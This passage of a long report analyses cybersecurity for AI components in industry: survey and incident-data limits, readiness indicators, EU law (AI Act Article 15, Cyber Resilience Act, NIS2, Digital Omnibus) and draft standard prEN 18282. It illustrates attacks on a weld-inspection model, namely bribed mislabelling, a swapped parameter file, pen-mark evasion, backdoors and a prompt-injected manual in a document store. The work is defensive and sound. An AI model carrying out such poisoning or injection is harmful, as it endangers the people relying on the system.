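Solving for p gives a range from about 2.5% to 10%. In a country with 10,000 companies that use AI, that could mean 250 to 1,000 victims. For five people out of 12, as in the study by Kakkad and colleagues, the same calculation gives a range from 19% to 68%.

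The formula accounts only for chance error, and none of these studies used a random sample. Participants were recruited through personal contacts, online communities and conferences. Suppose 5% of companies have suffered an attack, and people at those companies are three times as likely to answer a survey on the subject. About 14% of responses will then report an attack, however many people take part.

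The bias can also run the other way. In the 2022 survey, one person declined to take part because of confidentiality. Nine others declined after looking at the questionnaire because they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or considered it irrelevant to their field, so those who answered were probably better informed than practitioners in general.

### Safeguards on paper

In January and February 2024, the survey firm IFF Research (2025) interviewed businesses about AI safeguards on behalf of the UK technology ministry, DSIT. Of the businesses using AI, 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks, and 14% had not considered cybersecurity for AI. General cybersecurity was more advanced. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 59% of businesses had carried out a risk assessment covering cybersecurity in the previous 12 months.

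DSIT and the Home Office surveyed businesses on the subject again between August and December 2025. In their *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had cybersecurity measures for its risks. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that a third had no plans to introduce any.

The two surveys sampled different groups of businesses, so they don't show that British companies have become less careful since 2024. The earlier figures cover businesses that already used AI, in sectors the ministry had selected. The later ones include businesses that were only considering AI, and these had little reason to have secured products they had not yet bought.

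Companies that answer "yes" in such a survey may also have done very different things, from testing their models against attack to telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot. None of the surveys described here measures how well a company would detect an attack on its AI components or recover from one.

*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an opinion by ENISA's advisory group, recommends that the agency set minimum security standards for different kinds of AI system and organisation. It also calls for quantifiable metrics and benchmarks, and compares the idea to Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings. The opinion does not bind ENISA.

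### What an exercise adds

An exercise tests the people around a product. In the simplest kind, a facilitator describes an incident to the team and releases new facts during the day. For the weld station, the script might be:

- **9:00** A factory cuts open a weld that the station passed and finds a crack.
- **9:40** Four more cracked welds turn up, all with the same chalk mark.
- **11:00** The developer of the base model announces that someone replaced its file in March.
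- **14:00** A car maker asks which of the parts it has received are safe.

The team has to find the stations that run the affected version, move those lines to manual inspection, choose an earlier model to restore, and work out which parts need checking again. By evening the company knows how long each step took and what delayed the team, for example that nobody had kept the training photographs from before March.

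This doesn't show that the team would have noticed the attack, since the facilitator announced it. To find out, the company could load a deliberately weakened model on a test station, without telling the people who monitor it, and see whether they raise an alarm.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues suggest adding scenarios about attacks on AI systems to ENISA's Cyber Europe exercise. In one, an attacker manipulates a model that makes energy, medical or financial decisions. In another, the attacker tampers with a system at its vendor, which affects all the vendor's customers at once. The researchers also propose coordinated tests of how well specific AI systems withstand attack.

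In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society scored possible investments in AI security for cost-effectiveness. A shared library of tools and guidance came first, followed by specifications for top-tier red-teaming and then playbooks for responding to incidents. These scores are opinions about value for money and don't show that companies with a playbook recover faster.

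### What incident records contain

Incident records should be the best evidence of what attackers do, but they differ enormously in scope. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections, with counts updated to July 2026. One collection, from *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse and colleagues, 2024), combines earlier reports with newly collected ones. Another is the set of case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

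| Collection | Entries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | AI incidents of all kinds, with and without an attacker |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | AI failures, including discrimination and misinformation |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Cases from research papers and the media |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | AI security incidents |

The count for ATLAS may leave out recent additions. Even so, treating the OECD's 16,600 entries as attacks on AI greatly overstates the number of attacks. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) matched the database's entries to 47 AI vendors and found 320 relevant incidents, but these too include harms that involve no attacker. A case study based on a research paper may show only that an attack is possible.

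People also classify the same incident differently. In a study by Bieringer and colleagues, three team members labelled the same five incidents, and their labels overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed most about the kind of harm, and had trouble judging whether an attack would work on other systems. ChatGPT's labels overlapped with theirs by only about 55%, so automating the labelling will not quickly produce reliable statistics.

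The smaller collection is more useful to a manufacturer. Grosse and colleagues found that many of its 32 incidents stemmed from failures to follow established security and privacy practices. They suggest that access control may also help against direct attacks on AI. A company that has neglected passwords and access rights should probably fix those before it pays for adversarial training.

### Why attacks go unseen

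An attack enters the record only if someone notices that something went wrong, recognises it as an attack and reports it:

reported attacks = attacks × share noticed × share recognised × share reported

A rise in reported attacks can mean more attacks, better detection or a new duty to report. Suppose two industries each suffer 100 attacks a year. In the first, companies notice 20% of them, recognise half of those as attacks and report half of the ones they recognise, so five are reported. In the second, all three shares are 80%, so about 51 are reported. The second industry is better prepared, but it appears to suffer ten times as many attacks.

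Noticing an attack is the hardest step at the weld station, because the factory may discover a wrongly passed weld months later or never. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the evidence may be there too. Kumar and colleagues observed in 2020 that security analysts could not see into machine-learning systems, because events in those systems did not reach the software they used to monitor everything else.

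Companies can also delete logs of an attack before anyone discovers it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. They point out that the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, and that an attacker who compromises an agent gradually may go undetected for longer. The Act also doesn't specify that logs must record an agent's tool calls or what it writes to its memory. Without those records, an investigator may see a harmful action but be unable to trace it to the document that caused it.

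Companies may also choose not to report the incidents they find. The security firm NCC Group repeats a caveat from the British breaches survey that the survey's figures probably understate the problem, because they include only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that detailed reports could leak confidential data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

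Bieringer and colleagues expect better data once the AI Act's reporting duties produce first-hand accounts, because most incident collections now depend on the media. But those duties concern serious incidents, so a few cracked welds that an inspector catches in time would probably not qualify. Such near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about an attack, and a maker can still record them in its own files.

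The small number of documented attacks therefore doesn't show whether attacks are rare or common. Pustozerova and colleagues believe attackers still mostly prefer methods that need fewer resources, such as phishing and stolen passwords. That fits what Apruzzese and colleagues argue about real attackers, but both views rely partly on records with these gaps.

### Maturity models and readiness indices

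A maturity model is a questionnaire that places an organisation on a scale, usually from improvised to systematic. OWASP published an AI Maturity Assessment in 2025, based on its older model for software security. The assessment covers eight areas, including governance, data management, privacy and operations, with up to three levels in each. A company can use such a model to find missing processes and check a year later whether it has introduced them.

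The levels describe how a company works, not how often its products withstand an attack. Some of the areas, such as responsible AI, extend well beyond security. A company should look at its lowest score first, because an average can hide a serious gap, as it can in product tests.

Indices from security firms and consultancies get more publicity, but they mostly measure general cybersecurity. In May 2025, Cisco rated only 3% of European organisations as "mature", as Stieffatre reports in *According to Cisco, European organisations suffer from "alarming gaps" in their preparedness*. In the same index, 87% reported an "AI-related" security incident in the past year, but only 46% reported cyberattacks. The 87% must therefore include many incidents that respondents did not count as cyberattacks, so it can't be the share of companies whose models were attacked.

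PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025) reports that only 6% of organisations felt "very capable" of withstanding attacks across all the vulnerabilities in its survey. Counting only organisations that feel very capable on every point tends to produce a low figure. If 75% of organisations felt very capable against each of ten vulnerabilities, and their answers for each were independent, only about 6% would feel very capable against all ten.

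According to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*, more than one in four organisations that suffered a malicious attack in IBM's annual data breach study for 2026 described it as AI-driven. This figure covers attacks in which the attacker used AI, whatever the target. All three companies also sell security products or advice, so they benefit from alarming results. The figures aren't necessarily false, but a manufacturer can't use them to judge its own AI components.

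### Four indicators a company can use

A company can learn more from a few figures about its own systems. The figures proposed below draw on the studies and recommendations above but are not an established standard. The example is a manufacturer with several AI products and tools besides the weld station.

| Indicator | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | AI components with a recorded owner, version and supplier | 12 of 14 |
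| Systems tested | Components whose current version has been through an attack test | 6 of 14 |
| Time to restore | Hours from the alarm until a known good model is back in service | 72 hours |
| Exercised plan | Date of the last exercise, and how many of the problems it revealed are fixed | March 2026, 5 of 8 |

The inventory comes first because the other figures depend on it. A company can estimate how complete the inventory is by searching with two different methods. Suppose purchasing records show 12 AI components, a search of the company's network finds 10, and eight appear on both lists, so the company knows of 14. If the two searches are independent, the likely total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, so one component is probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because some tools, such as an assistant that an employee uses through a private account, are hard to find with either method.

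A company can easily inflate the share of systems it has tested. The maker in the example has tested nine components at some point, which is 75% of the 12 in its purchasing records. But it has tested the version now in use for only six of the 14 known components, or 43%. The company could also raise the figure by testing harmless systems first, so it should list by name every untested system that could injure someone or stop production.

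Companies should measure the time to restore up to the point when they have checked the restored model. Copying an old parameter file takes minutes, but finding a version from before the attack and testing it take longer. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues want ENISA to publish recovery protocols that cover restoring data, retraining models and making sure the retrained models contain no backdoors. If the model belongs to a supplier, the measured time should include the supplier's response.

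A short restoration time can still give false comfort, because it is counted only from when someone notices the attack. If a station inspects 2,000 welds a day and nobody notices a poisoned model for 90 days, the model has already judged 180,000 welds. Cutting the restoration time from five days to three would keep it from judging another 4,000. Wherever an investigation can establish when the attack began, the company should also record how long it went unnoticed.

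For the incident plan, the date of the last rehearsal is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. A plan last rehearsed before the company introduced its AI assistant doesn't cover the assistant, and problems left unfixed since the last exercise are a warning sign. Some of these figures will look worse as the company improves, because a better search finds more untested systems and a more realistic exercise takes longer. Management should expect this in the first year and not punish the people who report it.

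A firm with a single AI product can keep all four figures on one page. For companies without formal risk management, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues propose that ENISA provide a simple worksheet listing the minimum steps to take when adopting a system with an AI component.

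## What European law requires, and when

EU law sets many of companies' security duties, and three laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and the NIS2 Directive regulates companies in critical sectors. Only Article 15 of the AI Act lists attacks on AI components among its binding requirements, and it will not apply to any product before December 2027.

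### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and cybersecurity throughout its life. Cybersecurity includes resistance to the five kinds of attack the article lists. The provider, here the maker of the weld station, is responsible for meeting these requirements. If it fails, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

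The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article sets no maximum acceptable attack success rate, prescribes no test and describes no attacker. One maker could defend against a subcontractor with a pen and another against someone who can edit the digital image, and each could call its choice appropriate. Measures against the listed attacks are also required only "where appropriate", so a maker may leave out adversarial training if it can show that the loss of accuracy would do more harm than the attacks.

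It is less clear whether a manufacturer may leave out a defence because it costs too much. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on a similar risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer may not base that assessment on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The guidance isn't binding and concerns a different law, but a manufacturer that left out a defence only to save money would probably struggle to justify it under Article 15 too.

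The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This includes, for example, protecting the parameter file against theft. It does not oblige providers to make every product built on the model resistant to prompt injection. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

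### Which products fall outside

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or some forms of biometric identification. The second is when the system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

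Article 15 does not apply to other AI systems, however easy they are to attack. It normally does not cover a station that only sorts parts for quality, or most office assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but its provider must document that assessment before selling the system.

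Many older products are exempt as well. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

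| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the listed uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15 but narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience, automation or performance does not qualify.

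However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a maker can't escape the rules just by describing a product as quality control. Weld inspection is a borderline case, because a missed crack in a seat frame could injure a driver years later. Even a system that counts as a safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the other conditions, including the outside assessment of the product it belongs to.

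The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties, including those in Article 15, that duplicate other product laws. It may do so only where the other law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which products and duties are affected. A general requirement to secure a product's network connection should not be enough to replace Article 15, since it would not protect the model against poisoned training data.

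For manufacturers of industrial equipment, the most important change is that machinery moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, such as lifts and toys, but not to those covered by Section B laws. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

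### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

A connected product that is also a high-risk AI system has to meet two sets of cybersecurity requirements. The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act, is meant to spare its maker from proving the same thing twice. The product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions:

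- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access.
- The manufacturer's processes meet the Act's requirements for handling vulnerabilities, such as finding, fixing and disclosing them.
- The EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

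Because of the third condition, a maker cannot ignore attacks on the model. Suppose a high-risk version of the weld station has encrypted updates, strong passwords and a good process for fixing software bugs, but its maker has never considered whether a pen mark could make the station pass a cracked weld. The maker has then not shown the protection that Article 15 requires. Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties. A recital to the Cyber Resilience Act states that the risk assessment should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recital 77 of the AI Act likewise links the assessment to attempts by unauthorised outsiders to interfere with an AI system.

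The shortcut covers only cybersecurity. As Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, Article 15 still governs accuracy and robustness, so the maker must separately show that the station copes with blur or bad light. Conversely, meeting Article 15 does not count as meeting the Cyber Resilience Act.

As a rule, the maker follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both sets of requirements. The exception concerns products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", such as firewalls. If the AI Act lets the maker assess such a product itself but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter procedure, the stricter one applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Without this exception, a maker could avoid an outside check of a security product by turning it into a high-risk AI system.

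The Omnibus copied the shortcut into the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how it works. The Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, published on 27 July 2026, does not explain how the two Acts interact. Orrick reported in September that the Commission might cover this in later guidance. The Omnibus requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with the product laws in Section A, which do not include the Cyber Resilience Act.

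### Three versions of the weld camera

The basic station photographs welds, sorts parts and connects to the factory's network. It is not a high-risk AI system, so Article 15 does not apply and the shortcut is irrelevant. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply, and it also covers the maker's servers if the model runs on them and the station cannot work without the model. The Act does not usually cover software that customers only use remotely, such as a stand-alone assistant opened in a browser.

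The maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as customers can expect to use the product if that is shorter. According to the Act's official text, industrial products often stay in use much longer and so need longer support. The maker must also test the product regularly. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests is not enough, because the maker must review whether new threats call for new ones. A maker that reran a stored set of attacks every night but never added to it would therefore not meet this duty.

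Some of these duties fit conventional software better than machine-learning models. Manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A programmer can often fix one bug without changing anything else, but retraining a model to resist a pen mark may also change how it classifies unmarked welds. A factory may then have to accept different inspection results to get the security update.

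In the second version, the model also watches the robot arm that grinds the welds and stops it when a worker reaches in. This makes the station machinery with an AI safety function. Whether the station is high-risk depends on whether the law requires an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", so the maker must establish whether that term covers a model whose parameters stay fixed between updates.

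Even if the station is high-risk, Article 15 does not apply to it directly, because machinery is now in Section B. The maker will instead have to meet the equivalent requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. The shortcut therefore has little effect, since it deems a product to comply with an article that does not directly bind it. Its rule on procedure likewise refers to a part of the AI Act that does not apply to machinery. Until the Commission clarifies this, the maker should plan to follow the Machinery Regulation for safety and the Cyber Resilience Act for cybersecurity.

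In the third version, the station has no safety function but records who made each weld and rates the welders. Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is one of the listed uses, so Article 15 applies directly from 2 December 2027. The shortcut works as intended, but only from 11 December, nine days later, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start to apply.

| | Sorts parts | Also stops the robot arm | Also rates welders |
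|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 15 apply? | No | Not directly; equivalent rules by 2 August 2028 if high-risk | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does meeting that Act satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity duty? | Not needed | Unclear for the coming rules | Yes, on three conditions |
| Who assesses the product? | The maker | An outside body, if the safety function is "self-evolving" | The maker |

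The factory could also create the third version itself by using an ordinary station's verdicts to rate its welders. It would then become the provider and take over the duties under Article 15. The original maker would have to give it technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly specified that nobody should turn the station into a high-risk system. A maker that does not want this duty should include that restriction in its contract and instructions.

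The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A maker that downloads a free image model therefore has no right under this rule to ask the developer how the model was trained, but the maker is still responsible for the finished station.

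### Self-assessment and notified bodies

In a self-assessment, the maker checks its own product, keeps the technical documentation and signs the declaration of conformity. An authority may not look at the documentation unless something goes wrong. In a third-party assessment, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has approved for this work) examines the product or the maker's quality system before sale.

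Under the AI Act, providers assess most of the listed uses themselves. For biometric systems, they can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body.

AI in a regulated product under Section A follows the procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they apply harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, but they must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A manufacturer may therefore have to use a notified body if the cybersecurity standard is missing, even if every other standard is ready.

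Notified bodies may also be scarce at first. Those already approved under the product laws in Section A can assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus's entry into force. The Omnibus sorts their approvals by product law and type of AI, such as image systems or generative AI. It has no separate category for security testing, so a manufacturer should ask a notified body whether its staff can judge an adaptive attack.

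The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers assess ordinary products themselves and sets stricter procedures for important and critical ones. A product's class depends only on its core function. Weld inspection is not listed as an important or critical function, so the maker of the basic station can do its own assessment.

### Who must report an attack

Suppose an intruder breaks into the maker's update server and replaces the parameter file. Stations in several factories start passing cracked welds, and one factory has to stop production for two days. Up to three laws may require someone to report this.

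| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | A company in a covered sector | A significant incident affecting its services | 24 hours |
| AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Normally 15 days |

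The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to report the break-in, and its recitals give malicious code in an update channel as an example of a severe incident. The maker must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty also covers products already on the market.

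An attack on the model is harder to classify. The recitals describe a vulnerability as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used a flaw in the product to cause a security breach. A supplier who uses a chalk mark to get cracked welds past the model arguably does this, but the law's examples concern conventional weaknesses, such as faulty authentication. The maker doesn't have to report a mark that its own red team finds, though it may report flaws and near misses voluntarily.

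The 24 hours run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which may be months after the attack began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, a manufacturer is aware only once it has made an initial assessment and reached a reasonable degree of certainty. When the reporting platform opened, it had no field for that moment. A manufacturer that receives a complaint about cracked welds should therefore record when it began to suspect an attack and when it became reasonably certain.

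NIS2 applies to the factory as a company, whether or not its AI is high-risk. The directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and parts of manufacturing such as vehicles and machinery, and mostly exempts small companies. Covered companies must manage the risks to their network and information systems, including risks from suppliers. NIS2 does not list attacks on AI, but a car factory that depends on an inspection model has good reason to include the model in its risk management. The exact duties depend on national law, and in July 2026 the Commission was still urging member states to put the directive into effect.

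The AI Act's reporting duty would not cover the basic station. For high-risk systems, the duty will start to have practical effect when the postponed rules apply.

### What the 2026 Action Plan adds

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) deals mainly with how attackers and defenders use AI. Its nine key actions include access to advanced AI for European defenders, faster repair of software flaws and training for cybersecurity staff. None is aimed specifically at protecting the AI components of ordinary products.

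One sentence covers the attacks themselves, stating that companies must assess and mitigate data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in line with the AI Act. It usefully names prompt injection, which Article 15 does not, but it creates no new duty and comes with no deadline or funding. The Omnibus, which postponed Article 15, is dated one day later.

Some of the plan's other commitments could help indirectly. The Commission wants the EU to be able to evaluate AI models by 2027. These evaluations must cover cybersecurity, but their main purpose is to assess the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The plan also gives a combined figure of about €200 million in EU funding for AI-based security tools and the security of AI, without a breakdown. Three research projects due to start at the end of 2026 will develop AI that protects digital systems against attacks,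 including adversarial ones. A weld-station maker will probably benefit more from the planned work on open-source software, because its product depends on such software as well as on a model.

### Time for standards, or time for attackers

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. This argument is strong for security, because Article 15 leaves so many details undecided. Without a standard, the maker of the station that rates welders would have to decide alone how many attacks to try and which success rate to accept. A standard published a year later might require it to repeat the work. Without a standard, manufacturers of products under Section A could also lose the option of assessing them without a notified body. But the new dates are fixed, so the extra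 time will solve these problems only if the standards are published before those dates.

Trade unionists Ståhl and Romani, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), object that the change leaves workers without clear safeguards until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows why. They also argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their concern is justified for records and training data, but from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will already require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard.

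Other critics think the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU has only given itself more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

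Because older products are exempt, the delay will have effects long after it ends. A maker that first sells a welder-rating station in November 2027 can still sell identical stations in 2032 without meeting Article 15. The exemption may also discourage security fixes, because a maker could lose the exemption by redesigning the model to resist a new attack. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this problem because it has no such exemption for new units of an old design, so its duty to handle vulnerabilities will apply to the stations sold in 2032.

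The delay is therefore easier to justify for the formal assessment, which needs standards, than for the duty to resist attacks. A manufacturer can already test whether its station resists an attack by a subcontractor with a pen, and a factory that buys a station before the rules apply can make passing that test a condition of the contract.

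## The draft European standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves makers to decide which attackers to plan for, how to test and how much failure to accept. A harmonised standard could settle some of these questions. The one intended for attacks on AI components is CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, began work on the draft in October 2024 at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves the finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will gain a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to the authorities to disprove conformity.

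### Still a draft in December 2026

On 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 submitted prEN 18282 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft. The original schedule set this step for August 2025. In Germany, the public could comment on the draft until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry still lists it as "Not Published" and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

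According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), only one harmonised standard for the Act has been published, a quality management standard released in October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives its number as EN 18286:2026 and lists prEN 18282 as still under development.

The January date may be optimistic. The enquiry on the quality-management standard closed on 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so publication took another eight to nine months. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would appear in March or April 2027, but this estimate rests on only one example, and the two drafts may need different amounts of work. The Commission must also assess the finished text before citing it, and Article 15 starts to apply to the listed uses in December 2027.

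Until then, following the draft gives a maker no legal advantage, and its cover warns that the text may change without notice. A maker can still use the draft to prepare. Its introduction states that the standard can also apply to systems that are not high-risk, such as the basic weld station.

### What anyone can read for free

The draft's table of contents, introduction, scope and many of its definitions are free online. The requirements, about 25 pages in clauses 5 to 12, are in the full document, which the German standards body sells from €149.80. The free text shows which topics the draft covers and in what order, but not how strict the requirements are.

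### One poisoning attack, step by step

Clause 5 provides a framework connecting vulnerabilities, threats and measures. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as unchecked labels, and a threat is something that could exploit it, such as a labelling contractor with a reason to cheat. The next seven clauses set out steps that begin with the product's circumstances and end with its documentation. The table applies these steps to data poisoning at the weld station. The steps follow the draft's headings, but the entries are examples of what a maker might write.

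| Clause | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances | The maker trains on 500 photographs, all labelled by one outside contractor |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | Nobody checks the labels or records who changed them |
| 8 | Threats | A parts supplier pays the contractor to label ten cracked welds as sound |
| 9 | Risks | The station could pass similar cracks for months, which the maker considers unacceptable |
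| 10 | Measures | A second person labels a random sample of the photographs again |
| 11 | Tests | The maker plants ten false labels and checks whether the sample exposes them |
| 12 | Documentation | The file records all of this, and the instructions tell the factory to cut open some of the parts that passed |

Suppose the second person relabels n of the 500 photographs and recognises every false label in the sample. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is roughly:

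1 − (1 − n/500)¹⁰

The chance is about 89% with 100 photographs and about 95% with 130. Finding one false label is enough, because the maker would then check the rest.

The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats, which suits a field with few records of real attacks. The maker may not know whether anyone will ever bribe the contractor, but it can see that nobody checks the labels. Checking them would also catch honest mistakes.

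The step on risks could cause trouble because the draft defines risk in two ways. Its general definition, taken from the AI Act, is the probability and severity of harm. But it defines cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note connects this with harm to an organisation. A maker that counted only its own losses might accept a risk that endangers drivers. The European Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations, as a way to meet the Act's quality-management rules, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The draft is less exposed to this objection, because its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights and treats its results as input to the product's overall risk management, for which JTC 21 is writing a separate standard.

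The clause on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-teaming. It also has headings for the events that trigger a test, what testers assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. A maker that has planned its tests as described earlier will already have considered most of these points.

### Five kinds of measure for each attack

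For each category of attack in Article 15(5), clause 10 groups measures under the article's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The free text defines "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack at any time from training to operation, and "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time. The other three definitions are in the paid part, so the examples below use those verbs in their ordinary sense.

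| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict who can change labels | Relabel a random sample | Halt the next training run | Correct the labels and retrain | Cut open some of the parts that passed |
| Model poisoning | Check the base model's origin and hash | Scan it for backdoors | Stop using the affected version | Rebuild on a clean base model | Keep the model away from safety functions |
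| Evasion | Train on altered pictures | Compare the camera with a second sensor | Send the part to an inspector | Retrain on photographs of the marks | Inspect critical seams by hand |
| Confidentiality attack | Hide confidence scores | Watch for unusual numbers of queries | Suspend the account | Replace exposed passwords | Cap the number of queries |
| Model flaw | Use photographs of many suppliers' parts | Compare error rates for stamped and unstamped welds | Inspect stamped parts by hand | Add stamped, cracked welds to the training data | Repeat the comparison after each update |

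Some of these boxes are hard to fill. Once a competitor has seen a training photograph, the maker cannot undo the leak the way it could replace a stolen password, so most of the effort against confidentiality attacks has to go into prevention. Prevention and detection may both fail against a well-hidden backdoor, and the maker then depends on measures that limit the damage.

Clause 10.6, on generative models, is about a page long and, unlike the clauses for the other categories, has no subheadings for the five kinds of measure. The freely available definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection show that the drafters had these attacks in mind. But a company that makes an AI assistant may have to sort its measures into the five kinds itself, for example by treating the removal of tools as prevention and human approval as control.

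Clause 10 has no heading for attacks on availability, although the draft's definition of an incident includes loss of availability. If crafted pictures could slow a station down, its maker should therefore add that threat itself.

### Definitions wider than the law

In the AI Act, data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data set. The CEN-CENELEC definition also includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes", so it covers a false manual planted in the assistant's document store. If the manual also contains injected instructions, it could fall under two parts of clause 10.

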